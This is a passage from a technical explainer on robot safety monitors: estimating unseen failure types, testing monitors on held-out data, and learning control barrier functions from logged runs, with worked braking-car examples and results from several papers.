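The estimate is rough with so few violations. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error is at most about 0.618/*n*. With 100 violations, that is a typical error of up to 8 percentage points, as large as the estimate itself. The method's next formula estimates the chance that the next violation belongs to a type seen exactly once as 2/*n* times the number of types seen twice. The warehouse has no types seen twice, so this estimate is zero, even though eight types have occurred once. Lee and Böhme use a search algorithm to find a better formula for each dataset, which reduces the mean squared error by roughly 20%.

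The estimate also depends on how the company divides violations into types. If it classified the 50 shelving collisions by exact location, and each happened in a different place, 58 types would have occurred once and the estimate would be 58%. If it grouped the eight rare violations as "other", the estimate would be zero. The types should therefore reflect differences relevant to the monitor, and engineers should choose them before doing the calculation.

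Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) encounter the same problem in *Blind-Spot Mass*, where they apply the method to the situations a machine-learning system will face and extend it to situations that are in the data but have too few examples. For sensors that recognise what their wearer is doing, dividing 14 activities by tilt and intensity of movement produced 78 situations, and the share with too little data rose. With still finer divisions, about 95% of cases fell into situations with fewer than five examples. The figure was similar for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis. Such a high figure may be due more to the fineness of the categories than to the system's unreliability, since a model can often handle a slightly different tilt.

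Pal and colleagues also split a system's accuracy into two parts, one for situations with enough data and one for the rest. The same sum works for a monitor's true positive rate. If *B* is the share of violations that belong to unrecorded types, then:

overall rate = (1 − *B*) × rate on recorded types + *B* × rate on new types

Suppose the monitor catches 95% of violations of recorded types and 30% of new ones. With *B* at 8%, it catches about 90% overall. If the company moved its robots to a very different building where half of all violations were of new types, the monitor would catch only 62.5%, even though its detection rate for each group had not changed.

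The value of *B* also affects which improvements are worth making. When *B* is 8%, raising the rate on recorded types from 95% to 99% adds 3.7 percentage points overall, while raising the rate on new types from 30% to 50% adds 1.6. When *B* is 50%, the same improvements add 2 and 10 points.

The 8% figure applies only if future violations occur independently and come from the same population as the logged ones. A new building, a software update or a faulty batch of batteries would break these conditions, as would the filters that keep some violations out of the log. The Good–Turing estimate excludes any type of failure that never reaches the log, however common it is. The estimate also does not measure how much harm a new type would cause.

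### Do the categories fit new failures?

A related problem is that a list of failure types drawn up in one setting may not fit another. *RoboGAZE* (2026) tested this on AI-generated videos of robots, which can show a hand passing through a cup or an object vanishing, as well as ordinary mistakes such as a failed grasp. The researchers drew up 30 failure types from 12 earlier benchmarks and 120 clips made by three video generators, then used the list unchanged to label 914 other clips.

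Annotators using the list assigned 1,847 failures to one of its types. They marked another 73 as fitting none, but a senior review matched most of those to existing types. That left 12 failures outside the list, equal to 0.6% of the number that fitted.

People who have learned a list tend to look for what is on it, so the researchers ran a second check with annotators who had never seen the list. These annotators described in their own words every failure in 40 clips from two generators that had not been used to draw up the list. Another person then matched the 96 descriptions to the types. Of these, 81 fitted one type, 11 fitted two or more, and 4 (about 4%) fitted none. Inconsistent lighting and shadows came up more than once.

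This is good coverage for a list of 30 types, although one of them is a catch-all for other implausible movement. With only 96 failures, the true share outside the list could be between about 1% and 10%. The clips were also artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how often real robots fail in new ways. A monitor may also miss a failure that fits a category.

The difference between 0.6% and 4% is a warning for anyone who keeps a log, although the two checks also used different clips. If warehouse workers have to choose from a menu of 12 failure types, they may record a new kind of failure as one of those 12. The company would then underestimate *B*. A free-text field would help if someone reads the entries.

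### Tests that leave out types, periods and places

The Good–Turing estimate gives a value for *B*, but engineers still need to measure how many failures of new types the monitor catches. The usual test, which trains on a random 80% of the runs and tests on the other 20%, measures this poorly. On average, the test set would contain 20 violations, but only 1.6 would be of types that the training set lacked, so the result would depend almost entirely on familiar types.

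Random splits can also put near-copies of the same event in both the training and test sets. If a robot with a worn wheel hits shelving three times in a week, two of the collisions may end up in the training set and the third in the test set. The monitor could then catch the third by recognising that robot.

Research on malicious software gave an influential demonstration of this problem. Detectors of malicious Android apps had achieved published F1 scores as high as 0.99. (F1 combines the share of malicious apps caught with the share of alarms that are real, and 1 is perfect.) *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) argued that many such scores were too high because researchers had ignored the order in which the apps appeared. A detector could train on malicious apps from one year and be tested on older ones, which is impossible in real use. Many tests also contained an unrealistic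 share of malicious apps. *TESSERACT* re-examined three detectors on about 129,000 apps from a three-year period, training on earlier apps and testing on later ones, and confirmed that the published scores had been inflated.

Malware authors deliberately change their programs to escape detection, so a malware detector's performance may fall faster than a warehouse monitor's. But robots also get new software, loads and routes. The company could train its monitor on the first nine months of the log and test it on the last three. This would show how well the monitor handles the changes that happened in those three months, but not how well it would handle larger changes later.

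Engineers can also hold out a whole source of data, such as one warehouse or one model of robot. *RoboGAZE* tested its failure detector this way, keeping two video generators out of development. The detector and its closest rival both scored lower on clips from those generators, but the rival's score dropped more. As with held-out tasks, engineers also have to avoid using the held-out source to choose the alarm threshold.

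The most direct way to test whether a monitor catches new types of failure is to leave one type out of its training data. Engineers could remove all 12 collisions with people, train the monitor on the rest, and count how many of the 12 it catches. They would also have to remove near misses with people, and any stopped runs in which a worker feared such a collision, because these contain information about the omitted type. They could then repeat the test for each of the other types.

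A monitor will catch some kinds of failure missing from its log better than others. One trained only on collisions with shelving may catch many collisions with people, because the two are similar, but it might catch none of the robots that tip over on the ramp.

Each of the eight types that occurred once provides only one test of the monitor. If the monitor caught three of the eight, its true positive rate on rare types would be 37.5%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 76%. Across that interval, the overall true positive rate would vary by about 5 percentage points if *B* is 8%, and by more than 30 if *B* is 50%.

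Even these eight are types that someone noticed and recorded. Types missing from the log may be harder to detect for the same reason that nobody recorded them, and engineers have no examples of them to hold out for testing.

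## Barrier functions fitted to recorded runs

A monitor that uses known physics can extrapolate beyond its log, and control barrier functions are widely used to build physics into a safety filter. A control barrier function, *h*, assigns a number to every state of a system, and the states where *h* is zero or more form the safe set. A classifier could draw the same kind of boundary, but *h* must also satisfy a condition on how fast it changes, which ensures that some available action always keeps the system in the safe set.

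Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, give the condition for systems of this form:

rate of change of *x* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

Here *x* is the state and *u* is the control input, such as how hard a car brakes. The function *f* describes how the state changes without any input, and *g* describes how strongly the input affects it. For *h* to be a control barrier function, every state in the safe set must have at least one available input for which:

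rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. The simplest *α* is a constant times *h*. If the constant is 1 per second, *h* may fall by up to 20 a second when it is 20, up to 2 a second when it is 2, and not at all when it is zero. A system that starts in the safe set and always uses an input that meets the condition therefore never leaves the set. Control theorists call such a set forward invariant.

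Earlier versions of the condition never allowed *h* to fall, which Ames and colleagues considered too restrictive. Under that rule, a car could not drive towards an obstacle even from a kilometre away.

### A braking car

Suppose a car is *d* metres from a stationary obstacle, travels at *v* metres per second and can brake at up to *a* metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), so a natural barrier function is the distance left over after stopping:

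*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

If *a* is 5 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the obstacle, *h* is 20. At 8 metres, *h* is −2, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s even with full braking.

The distance shrinks at speed *v*, and the speed changes at the car's acceleration *u*, which is negative when it brakes. The rate of change of *h* is therefore −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*). Full braking makes this zero, so a car with *h* at zero can keep it there until it stops. If *α*(*h*) is simply *h*, the condition becomes:

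*u* ≤ 5 × (*h*/*v* − 1)

The table shows the result for a car at 10 m/s.

| Distance (m) | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 (full braking) |
| 8 | −2 | −6 (impossible) |

To turn *h* into a safety filter, engineers have a computer solve a small optimisation problem at every moment. It finds the input *u* that minimises

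(*u* − requested input)²

among the inputs that satisfy the condition and that the car can produce. If the driver tries to accelerate at 1 m/s² from 15 metres away, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. If the driver is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is a square and the condition is linear in *u*. Computers solve such problems quickly. Ames and colleagues report that controllers of this general form have run between 200 and 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

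Finding a suitable *h* is harder. The distance *d* alone would not work, because its rate of change is −*v*, which braking cannot change instantly, so the condition would allow either every input or none. Ames and colleagues give a way to build barrier functions in such cases, but it may fail when inputs have limits, as brakes do. In 2016 they called designing barrier functions under those limits an open question. The stopping-distance formula works here because it already includes the limit on braking.

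A classifier trained on examples may learn a much cruder rule. If every car in a log travels at 10 m/s, the classifier can learn that anything closer than 10 metres is unsafe, but the log has no examples of how speed changes that distance. The classifier may then label a car safe when it is 30 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, even though the car needs 40 metres to stop and will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s.

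The formula gets this case right because its designer included the physics of braking. For a drone or a walking robot, there may be no known formula that works, so researchers train a neural network as the barrier function. The network may make the same mistake as the classifier if the log it is trained on contains only one speed.

### Three penalties

Training a neural barrier function usually involves three penalties, one for each property that *h* should have. In the version that Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use, they are:

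safe-state penalty = *m*₁ − *h*

unsafe-state penalty = *m*₂ + *h*

rate penalty = *m*₃ − (rate of change of *h* + *α*(*h*))

Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties, with any negative penalty set to zero. The first applies to states labelled safe and pushes *h* above a margin *m*₁. The second applies to states labelled unsafe and pushes *h* below −*m*₂. The third applies where a recorded action took the system from one safe state to another, and pushes the network to satisfy the barrier condition for that action.

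Suppose the first two margins are 0.5 and the third is 0.1. A safe state with *h* at 0.3 has a penalty of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If *h* is falling by 0.6 per second and *α*(*h*) is *h*, the rate penalty is 0.1 − (−0.6 + 0.3) = 0.4. Training can reduce the rate penalty by raising *h* in that state or by making *h* fall more slowly along the recorded path.

Without the third penalty, the network would be an ordinary classifier. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) criticize an earlier method on the same grounds. It fitted a boundary between safe and unsafe states, but its training did not ensure that the system had an action that would keep it on the safe side.

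The rate penalty can also reveal bad labels. If engineers label only the collision as unsafe, a car 8 metres away at 10 m/s counts as safe. The first penalty pushes *h* up at 8 metres and the second pushes it down at the collision, so *h* must cross zero in between. The barrier condition rules out that crossing, so no network can bring all three penalties to zero along the path. A large remaining penalty suggests that some states labelled safe may be ones where a collision can no longer be avoided.

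Small penalties are limited evidence that the barrier function is valid, because they are computed only at the sampled states. The network could violate the condition anywhere between those states.

### Proving the condition between samples

Robey and colleagues show how to close those gaps with a proof. Their method uses an expert's safe runs and the actions the expert took, and needs no recorded violations. It assumes that engineers know the system's dynamics and can state which positions are allowed.

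The method draws a ball of radius *ε* around every recorded state. These balls form the region where the barrier function has to work, and engineers shrink or omit any ball that extends into forbidden positions. The method then wraps a thin layer around the region and labels every state in it unsafe. A computer can generate sample states in this layer, so the system never has to enter it to collect data.

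The proof relies on a Lipschitz constant, *L*, which limits how steep a function can be. If two states are a distance *ε* apart, *h* can differ between them by at most *L* × *ε*. For the unsafe layer, the argument has three steps:

1. Choose samples so that every state in the layer is within *ε* of one of them.
2. Train *h* to be at or below −*m* at every sample.
3. Check that *L* × *ε* is less than *m*.

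Between samples, *h* can then rise to at most −*m* + *L* × *ε*, which is still negative, so *h* is negative throughout the layer. The system would have to pass through the layer to escape, so the safe set lies inside the region that the expert's runs cover.

The same argument shows that *h* is zero or more around the safe samples and that the barrier condition holds between recorded states. For the barrier condition, the proof uses the expert's action. If that action satisfies the condition with some margin in one state, it still satisfies the condition in nearby states, so each of those states has at least one suitable action.

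The researchers tested this on a system with two state variables. The margins and spacings they chose imply how steep each function could be:

| Property | Margin | Spacing *ε* | Steepest slope allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* is negative in the unsafe layer | 0.3 | 0.0333 | 9 |
| *h* is zero or more around safe samples | 0.1 | 0.0167 | 6 |
| The barrier condition holds | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.6 |

The trained function met all three requirements, so its safe set was provably safe. The expert's runs covered a ring with radii of about 0.13 and 0.47, but the safe set was a thinner ring with radii of about 0.23 and 0.40 and roughly half the area. Some shrinkage is unavoidable because *h* needs space at the edges to fall from its positive margin to its negative one without becoming too steep.

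In simulation, the filter also guided the system back to the ring from starting points well outside the region the proof covers. Robey and colleagues suggest the smoothness they imposed during training helped *h* generalise.

The proof also affects which runs are worth recording. According to the paper, experts should demonstrate how to move away from danger, because those actions make *h* rise and satisfy the condition by a wide margin. A run with a near miss and a skilful recovery is therefore more useful than one that never came close to an obstacle, which provides little evidence of how to escape one.

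### How many samples a proof needs

The number of samples grows very quickly with the number of state variables. To cover a region of width *r* in *d* dimensions, engineers need roughly (*r*/*ε*)^*d* samples. If the region is one unit wide and *ε* is a sixtieth of a unit, as in the two-variable test, the numbers are:

| State variables | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 216,000 |
| 4 | about 13 million |
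| 6 | about 47 billion |

A robot that recorded 100 states a second would need almost 15 years to collect 47 billion, even if it never repeated a state. Robey and colleagues point out that experts use only a small part of the state space, so the region to cover is smaller. This reduces *r* but doesn't change the exponent.

Their second test had six state variables, the positions and headings of two aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. They trained one neural network on 400 runs by an automatic controller, and another on runs by people who steered both aircraft in a video game. With either network, the filter kept the aircraft apart in every test, and every test started from a position that would have led to a collision without the filter. A barrier function that other researchers had derived by hand let the aircraft pass closer together, which suggests that the learned ones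 were more cautious. This evidence comes from trials, and the paper reports a full check of the proof's conditions only for the two-variable system.

Neural networks also make the proof harder because computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is intractable in general. Multiplying the norms of its weight matrices gives an upper bound, but usually a very loose one. The barrier condition also involves the slope of *h*, and Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to bound how fast a network's slope changes except by sampling it after training.

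*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to systems whose dynamics and sensors engineers know only approximately. They add a safety allowance to the barrier condition for each source of error. They also replace the artificial layer with recorded states at the edge of the data, which they label unsafe. To find the edge, they count how many other recorded states have a given state among their 200 nearest neighbours. States with low counts are probably at the edge. In their driving test, the method relabelled 40% of the expert's safe states as unsafe.

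That test used the driving simulator CARLA. The researchers fitted the barrier function to recordings of one left turn so that it would keep a car in its lane, then tested it on a course that was not in the recordings. One of the test runs there ended in a collision, even with exact knowledge of the car's state. The car strayed further from the lane than the expert did, and the difference was larger when it had to estimate its position in the lane from a camera. According to the paper, satisfying all of the proof's conditions may be impossible in practice. Engineers then have to decide how many broken conditions they can accept, and the barrier function is no longer proven safe.

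### Working backwards from a failure

In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) give up the proof that covers states between samples so that they can learn from larger and less orderly logs. Their method, Value-Guided Offline Control Barrier Functions, does not need expert runs and learns the barrier function without a model of the system's dynamics.

The method starts with a function *ℓ* that engineers supply. It is negative in failed states and zero or more in all others. In one test, *ℓ* is the distance from a vehicle to the edge of an obstacle. On its own, *ℓ* can only detect a failure, since a car that is 8 metres from a wall has a positive *ℓ* whether it is parked or about to crash. The method therefore carries information about failures backwards through the log:

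*B*(this state) = the lower of *ℓ*(this state) and the best *B*(next state)

"Best" means the highest value that any action can lead to. A state scores below zero if it is a failure or if every action leads to a state that scores below zero. *B* is the lowest *ℓ* the system will reach if it acts as well as possible from now on.

Suppose a failure means coming within 1 metre of a wall, so *ℓ* is the distance minus 1. Two cars start 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. One coasts and the other brakes at 5 m/s². The table traces each run separately, from the bottom row up.

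| Time (s) | Coasting: *ℓ* | Coasting: *B* | Braking: *ℓ* | Braking: *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | −1 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | −1 | 11.5 | 9 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 9 | 9 |

Both runs start in the same state, and braking leads to its best next state. The starting state therefore has a combined score of 9 and is safe. One second later, the coasting car still scores −1, which is correct because it is now 10 metres from the wall and needs all 10 to stop.

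This partly solves the problem of labelling failed runs. Because the log includes the braking run, the recursion scores the coasting run's starting state as recoverable. If the log contained only the coasting run, the starting state would score −1 too, and the filter would intervene earlier than necessary.

### The discount

The recursion has false solutions. A network that gave every state the same very low score, say −100, would satisfy it, because each state's score would equal the lower of *ℓ* and the next state's score. The filter would then treat every state as unsafe.

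To rule this out, Tayal and colleagues mix in a little of *ℓ* at every step:

target = (1 − *γ*) × *ℓ*(this state) + *γ* × the lower of *ℓ*(this state) and *B*(next state)

They set the discount factor *γ* to 0.99. If every state scored −100 and *ℓ* were 9, the target would be 0.09 − 99 = −98.91, so training would keep raising the score until the false solution disappeared.

The discount also makes distant failures look less serious. In the example, the target for the coasting car at one second is 0.09 − 0.99 = −0.90 instead of −1. This error grows over many steps. If *ℓ* stayed at 9 throughout the approach to an unavoidable failure with a score of −1, a state 11 steps earlier would score just above zero and count as safe. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the error but makes training less stable.

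### Staying with recorded actions

The formula uses the best next state that any action could reach, but the log contains only the outcomes of actions that were taken. A network could predict the outcomes of other actions, but picking the highest of many predictions favours overestimates. If no recorded car ever swerved at high speed, the network might give swerving a high score because the log contains no example to correct the error.

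The target above therefore uses only the next state recorded in the log. This creates a different problem when several runs pass through similar states, because ordinary squared-error training would average their outcomes. If half the cars coasted and half braked, the starting state would score (−1 + 9)/2 = 4. If nine in ten coasted, it would score zero. The filter needs a score that reflects what a careful driver could have done, but the average reflects how the recorded drivers behaved.

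Tayal and colleagues solve this with an expectile loss, which penalises scores that are too low more than scores that are too high:

loss = *τ* × (target − *B*)² if *B* is too low

loss = (1 − *τ*) × (target − *B*)² if *B* is too high

With *τ* at 0.5, the two errors count equally and the result is the average. With *τ* at 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size. The results for the two-car example, ignoring the discount, are:

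| Share of cars that braked | Average | *τ* = 0.9 | *τ* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 0.0 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| 1% | −0.9 | −0.2 | 4.0 |

A high *τ* brings the score close to the best recorded outcome without evaluating any action that is missing from the log. But a good action can be so rare that the score stays negative, as in the bottom row at 0.9. No value of *τ* would show that braking works if the log contained no braking.

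A high *τ* is also risky when outcomes depend on luck. If a gust of wind slowed one car in a hundred, the loss would treat that slowdown as something the driver could choose. Near misses are similarly ambiguous, because a driver may have avoided the violation through luck or through control.

The finished barrier function goes into the usual quadratic program. The filter also needs a dynamics model to predict how each input will change *B*, so the method trains a second network as this model on the same log. If no available input meets the barrier condition, the filter relaxes the condition as little as possible.

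### How well V-OCBF worked

The main test used a simulated vehicle that moved at constant speed and had to steer around a circular obstacle. The log came from 1,500 runs with random steering. A controller that imitated the log, used without a filter, avoided the obstacle in only 49% of test runs. The table shows results over 500 test runs, repeated with five random seeds. The last column gives the estimated share of the state space from which the vehicle can start safely.

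| Method | Safe runs | Safe starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 48.9% | 42.5% |
| Imitation with Robey and colleagues' barrier | 92.5% | 81.9% |
| FISOR, offline reinforcement learning without a filter | 95.8% | 90.1% |
| Imitation with V-OCBF | 98.3% | 92.6% |

Two other barrier methods, iDBF and CCBF, are cautious about unfamiliar states and kept the vehicle safe in 92.9% and 93.6% of runs. In 500 runs, V-OCBF would have about 9 collisions, FISOR 21, and Robey and colleagues' method 38. V-OCBF is clearly better, although the comparison with Robey and colleagues' method is probably a little unfair, because they designed it for expert runs and known dynamics, and here it had to use a learned model of the dynamics.

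In a second test, a boat had to avoid two obstacles in a river whose current could push it into them. V-OCBF kept it safe in 97.6% of runs, compared with 88.4% for the best alternative. V-OCBF also had the lowest violation rate on all five simulated robots tested, which walked, ran or swam and had to stay within a speed limit.

The choice of *τ* affected the results. For the vehicle, the share of safe runs rose steadily from 96.5% with *τ* at 0.5 to 98.3% at 0.99. The vehicle's movements involved no chance, so there was no luck to mislead the method. For a one-legged hopping robot, whose public dataset contains some randomness, 0.9 worked better:

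| *τ* | Hopper's reward | Hopper's violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 770 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 527 | 0.27 |

At 0.5 the robot was safe but achieved very little, because the barrier function reflected average behaviour and ruled out too much. At 0.99 the robot began to break the speed limit.

Errors in the dynamics model mattered less. Safe runs rose from 98.3% to 99.5% when the filter used the vehicle's true dynamics instead of the learned model, and fell to 96.3% when the researchers cut the model's training to a quarter of the usual length. Only 94.6% of runs were safe when the barrier function itself was trained with the learned model. Tayal and colleagues attribute this to the model's predictions for actions missing from the log.

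The paper proves that the filter keeps the system in its safe set from one step to the next only when the barrier function and its calculated rate of change are both exact. Neither is exact in practice. The paper states that the learned function "is not a formally verified certificate" and that the method does not train for worst-case disturbances. The 1.7% failure rate in the simplest test is consistent with these limitations.

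These tests also provide little evidence about the effect of gaps in the log. Random steering from random starting points covers a three-variable state space thoroughly, including many approaches to the obstacle. A company's log would contain mostly careful driving, with few examples of what happens after a bad turn.

### New routes and new failures

Working backwards can reveal a danger that no single run shows. Suppose that in one run in a warehouse log, a robot was 1 metre from a shelf, moving at 3 m/s, and hit it. In another run, a robot rolled down a ramp and reached almost the same position and speed before a worker pressed the emergency stop. No recorded run down the ramp ended in a collision. But the recursion gives the states on the ramp a negative score because they led to nearly the same state from which the first robot crashed, unless another run shows how to avoid the collision.

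The barrier function has then identified a new route into a known failure from a run that was stopped before anyone saw its outcome. This works only if engineers remove the worker's intervention from the data, since otherwise the emergency stop would look like an action that the robot can rely on.

The method cannot find a new kind of failure, because the engineers define failure when they write *ℓ*. If *ℓ* is the distance to the nearest shelf, a robot with a burning battery in the middle of an empty aisle gets a high score, even if the log contains a hundred battery fires. Training applies *ℓ* to every recorded state and carries the results backwards, rather than looking for violations in the log.

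Engineers can add failures to *ℓ* by taking the lowest of several measures, as Tayal and colleagues do for the two obstacles in the river. A warehouse could use the lower of the distance to the shelf and how many degrees the battery is below its safe limit, with both scaled to comparable units. The method would then determine which states lead to overheating. But someone must first think to include battery temperature and know its safe limit. They can't get that limit from the log if, as in the example of the two warehouses, no recorded battery ever got hot.

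Yang and Sibai offer a partial way around this by inferring the failure set from what experts avoid. They give the example of tailgating, which drivers recognise but would find hard to define exactly. Their method requires the system's dynamics and a reference controller, which pursues the same goal as the expert but ignores safety. It then repeats these steps:

1. Simulate the reference controller with a filter based on the current estimate of what is unsafe.
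2. Train a network to tell the simulated states from those the expert visited.
3. Treat states that only the simulation visits as unsafe, and update the filter.

If the reference controller would drive right up to a lorry's bumper and the expert always keeps its distance, the network learns that the space behind the bumper is unsafe. After the last round, the network labels a fresh set of simulated runs, and the barrier function is then trained on these labels with the three usual penalties. In four simulated tasks, including a pendulum and a drone, it performed comparably to a barrier function trained on the true labels.

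This removes the need to write down *ℓ*, but the method then depends on what the expert knows. If experts avoid an aisle out of habit, the method wrongly marks it as unsafe. The more serious error occurs when experts do not know about a hazard, because they drive through it as readily as the reference controller does and the method has no difference to learn from. The method also needs new simulations, so a team with only a fixed log and no simulator could not use it.

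The method of Robey and colleagues offers some protection against unknown failures because it labels all states just outside the expert's runs as unsafe, whether or not a hazard is known there. A robot that stays within the states the expert visited will not meet a hazard that exists only elsewhere. This protection covers only the variables included in the state. If those are position and speed, a robot with an overheating battery can follow the expert's path exactly, and the barrier function will rate every step as safe.

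## Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

If a monitor cannot classify states unlike those in its log, engineers can have it treat all of them as unsafe and keep the system in familiar ones. Robey and colleagues use one form of this strategy when they label everything outside the expert's runs as unsafe. In the example of the two warehouses with the same log, such a monitor would raise an alarm at 65°C in both, catching the fires in one and raising false alarms in the other.

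### Known attacks and unusual traffic

Network security faced the same choice earlier. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, divide intrusion detection into misuse detection and anomaly detection. A misuse detector looks for the patterns of known attacks, so it misses an attack nobody has described. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like, such as how long sessions last and how much data they carry, and flags traffic that doesn't fit. It can catch a new attack, but it may also flag an unusually large backup.

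Sommer and Paxson list the serious consequences of errors among the main obstacles to using machine learning for network intrusion detection. Each false alarm takes an analyst's time, and most alarms will be false because attacks are rare, as Axelsson argues. Stanford lecture slides that cite Sommer and Paxson's paper recommend narrowing the detector's scope and preferring classification to outlier detection.

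The numbers are similar in the warehouse. If 2% of the safe runs include something new but harmless, such as a different pallet or low sun through a window, an anomaly detector would raise 1,992 false alarms. If it also caught all eight violations whose types occurred only once, one alarm in 250 would be for a real violation.

A safety filter's false alarms are easier to tolerate because nobody has to investigate them, but the filter has to determine which actions will keep the robot in familiar states.

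### Unsafe states from unlikely actions

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, train a barrier function for this purpose from camera images of safe runs alone. Their method, iDBF, invents the unsafe examples it needs:

1. Train a model to imitate the recorded runs. For any state, it gives common actions a high probability density and rare ones a low density.
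2. At each recorded state, draw random actions and keep those with a density below a chosen threshold.
3. Use a learned model of the dynamics to predict where each of these unlikely actions would lead after one time step.
4. Label the predicted states unsafe and the recorded states safe, then train the barrier function with the usual three penalties.

Predicting only one step ahead keeps the invented states close to the recorded ones, which helps the network learn the edge of the data. The engineers still have to make sure the log contains no doomed states, because the method labels every recorded state safe.

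In a simulated room with a square obstacle, a controller that headed straight for its goal spent 46.7% of the time in collision or outside the room. With the filter, this fell to 0.3%. In a simulated corridor, a car that could only drive straight ahead spent 81.0% of the time in collision without the filter and 1.6% with it. The training data for the car were 450 five-second clips of a person driving.

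A simpler filter that rejected unlikely actions did worse, even though it had access to the system's true state. At its strictest setting, it still allowed collisions 2.5% of the time in the room and 8.8% in the corridor, and it changed the controller's actions more than iDBF did. Castañeda and colleagues argue that such filters ignore the long term. A series of ordinary actions can bring a car to a place where every remaining action is bad, and a barrier function can rule out the actions that lead there.

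The method comes with no proof for the states between samples.

### Lower scores instead of unsafe labels

An unlikely action can still lead to a familiar state. Suppose that in the log, every robot that passed one point was driving north, and another run passed 10 centimetres to the west. Driving west from the first point is unlikely, so iDBF may label the state to the west unsafe, even though it also labels that state safe because the other run passed through it.

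Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, avoid these contradictory labels. Their conservative control barrier function, or CCBF, trains on both safe and unsafe runs. At each safe state, the method draws random actions, predicts the next state for each, and adds this term to the usual penalties:

conservative penalty = *τ* × ln(sum of exp(*h*/*τ*) over the predicted next states)

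This is a smoothed maximum, and a smaller *τ* brings it closer to the true maximum. If three predicted states have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0 and *τ* is 0.7, the penalty is 2.12, and about 84% of the downward push falls on the state with a score of 2.0. Training therefore mainly lowers the scores of whichever reachable states look safest.

If such a state resembles recorded safe states, the safe-state penalty pushes its score back up, but if the log has nothing like it, the score falls. Tabbara and Sibai adapted this from conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. The original compares the sampled scores with the score of the recorded next state, so training could also reduce the penalty by raising the recorded state's score. CCBF prevents this. Without that change, collisions in the test below averaged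 46.7% instead of 1.3%.

In that test, a simulated robot had to steer around a circular obstacle using overhead images, with 50 runs for each pairing of a controller and a filter. The first two columns of figures are the paper's averages. The unfiltered average covers two controllers that imitate recorded runs, but the filtered averages also include a third, which heads for the goal regardless of obstacles. The last two columns cover only the two that imitate recorded runs.

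| Filter | Runs with a collision | Runs reaching the goal | Collisions, shared controllers | Goals, shared controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 95.0% | 29.0% | 95.0% |
| Ordinary neural barrier | 14.0% | 60.0% | 11.0% | 73.0% |
| CCBF | 1.3% | 79.3% | 0% | 90.0% |
| iDBF | 34.7% | 96.0% | 12.0% | 97.0% |

iDBF looks worse than no filter in the paper's averages, but it cut collisions by more than half on the shared controllers. The third controller, which collided in 80% of runs with iDBF, accounts for the difference. CCBF reduced that rate to 4%, but the controller reached the goal in only 58% of runs. A run could include a collision and still reach the goal. With CCBF, the shared controllers had no collisions in 100 runs and reached the goal slightly less often than with no filter. By the rule of three, their true collision rate with CCBF could still be as high as about 3%.

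In a simpler version of the task, where the filters received the robot's position instead of an image, the ordinary barrier did as well as CCBF. Neither had any collisions, and they reached the goal in 93.5% and 93.1% of runs. The 2,000 training runs probably covered the two-dimensional space so well that few unfamiliar states remained.

iDBF reached the goal in only 5.8% of runs on this task and collided in 34.5%. Tabbara and Sibai blame contradictory labels, since the recorded runs lay close together and many of the invented unsafe states overlapped with them. They also found iDBF very sensitive to its density threshold.

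The source of the data may help explain why Castañeda and colleagues got much better results in a similar room. Their robot took random actions and they discarded any run with a collision, so the actions missing near the obstacle were mostly dangerous. Tabbara and Sibai's runs came from a controller with a goal, so an action may have been missing only because it led away from that goal. In the later vehicle test by Tayal and colleagues, iDBF and CCBF were about equally safe.

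An experiment with a simulated swimming robot supports the case against hard labels. Tabbara and Sibai labelled as unsafe every state that a random action could reach, however unlikely the action. The average penalty for breaking the speed limit rose from 1.5 without a filter to 6.9 with a filter based on these labels. With CCBF, it was 0.6.

### Which states before a crash were safe

CCBF still needs a label for each state it trains on, and the states just before a crash are the hardest to label. In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) initially label only the collision itself as unsafe and leave the states just before it unlabelled. On their real robot, the unlabelled period is the 1.35 seconds before each collision (nine steps of 0.15 seconds).

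After a tenth of the training, the method begins to label the rest. A second network, the actor, proposes the safest action it can find in each unlabelled state, and a model of the dynamics predicts the result. The unlabelled state counts as safe if the predicted state meets two conditions:

- The current barrier function gives it a positive score.
- It is familiar, according to a separate network.

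The familiarity network has two outputs, which are trained to separate safe from unsafe states using thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9. A state passes only if both outputs exceed their thresholds, and otherwise it counts as unsafe.

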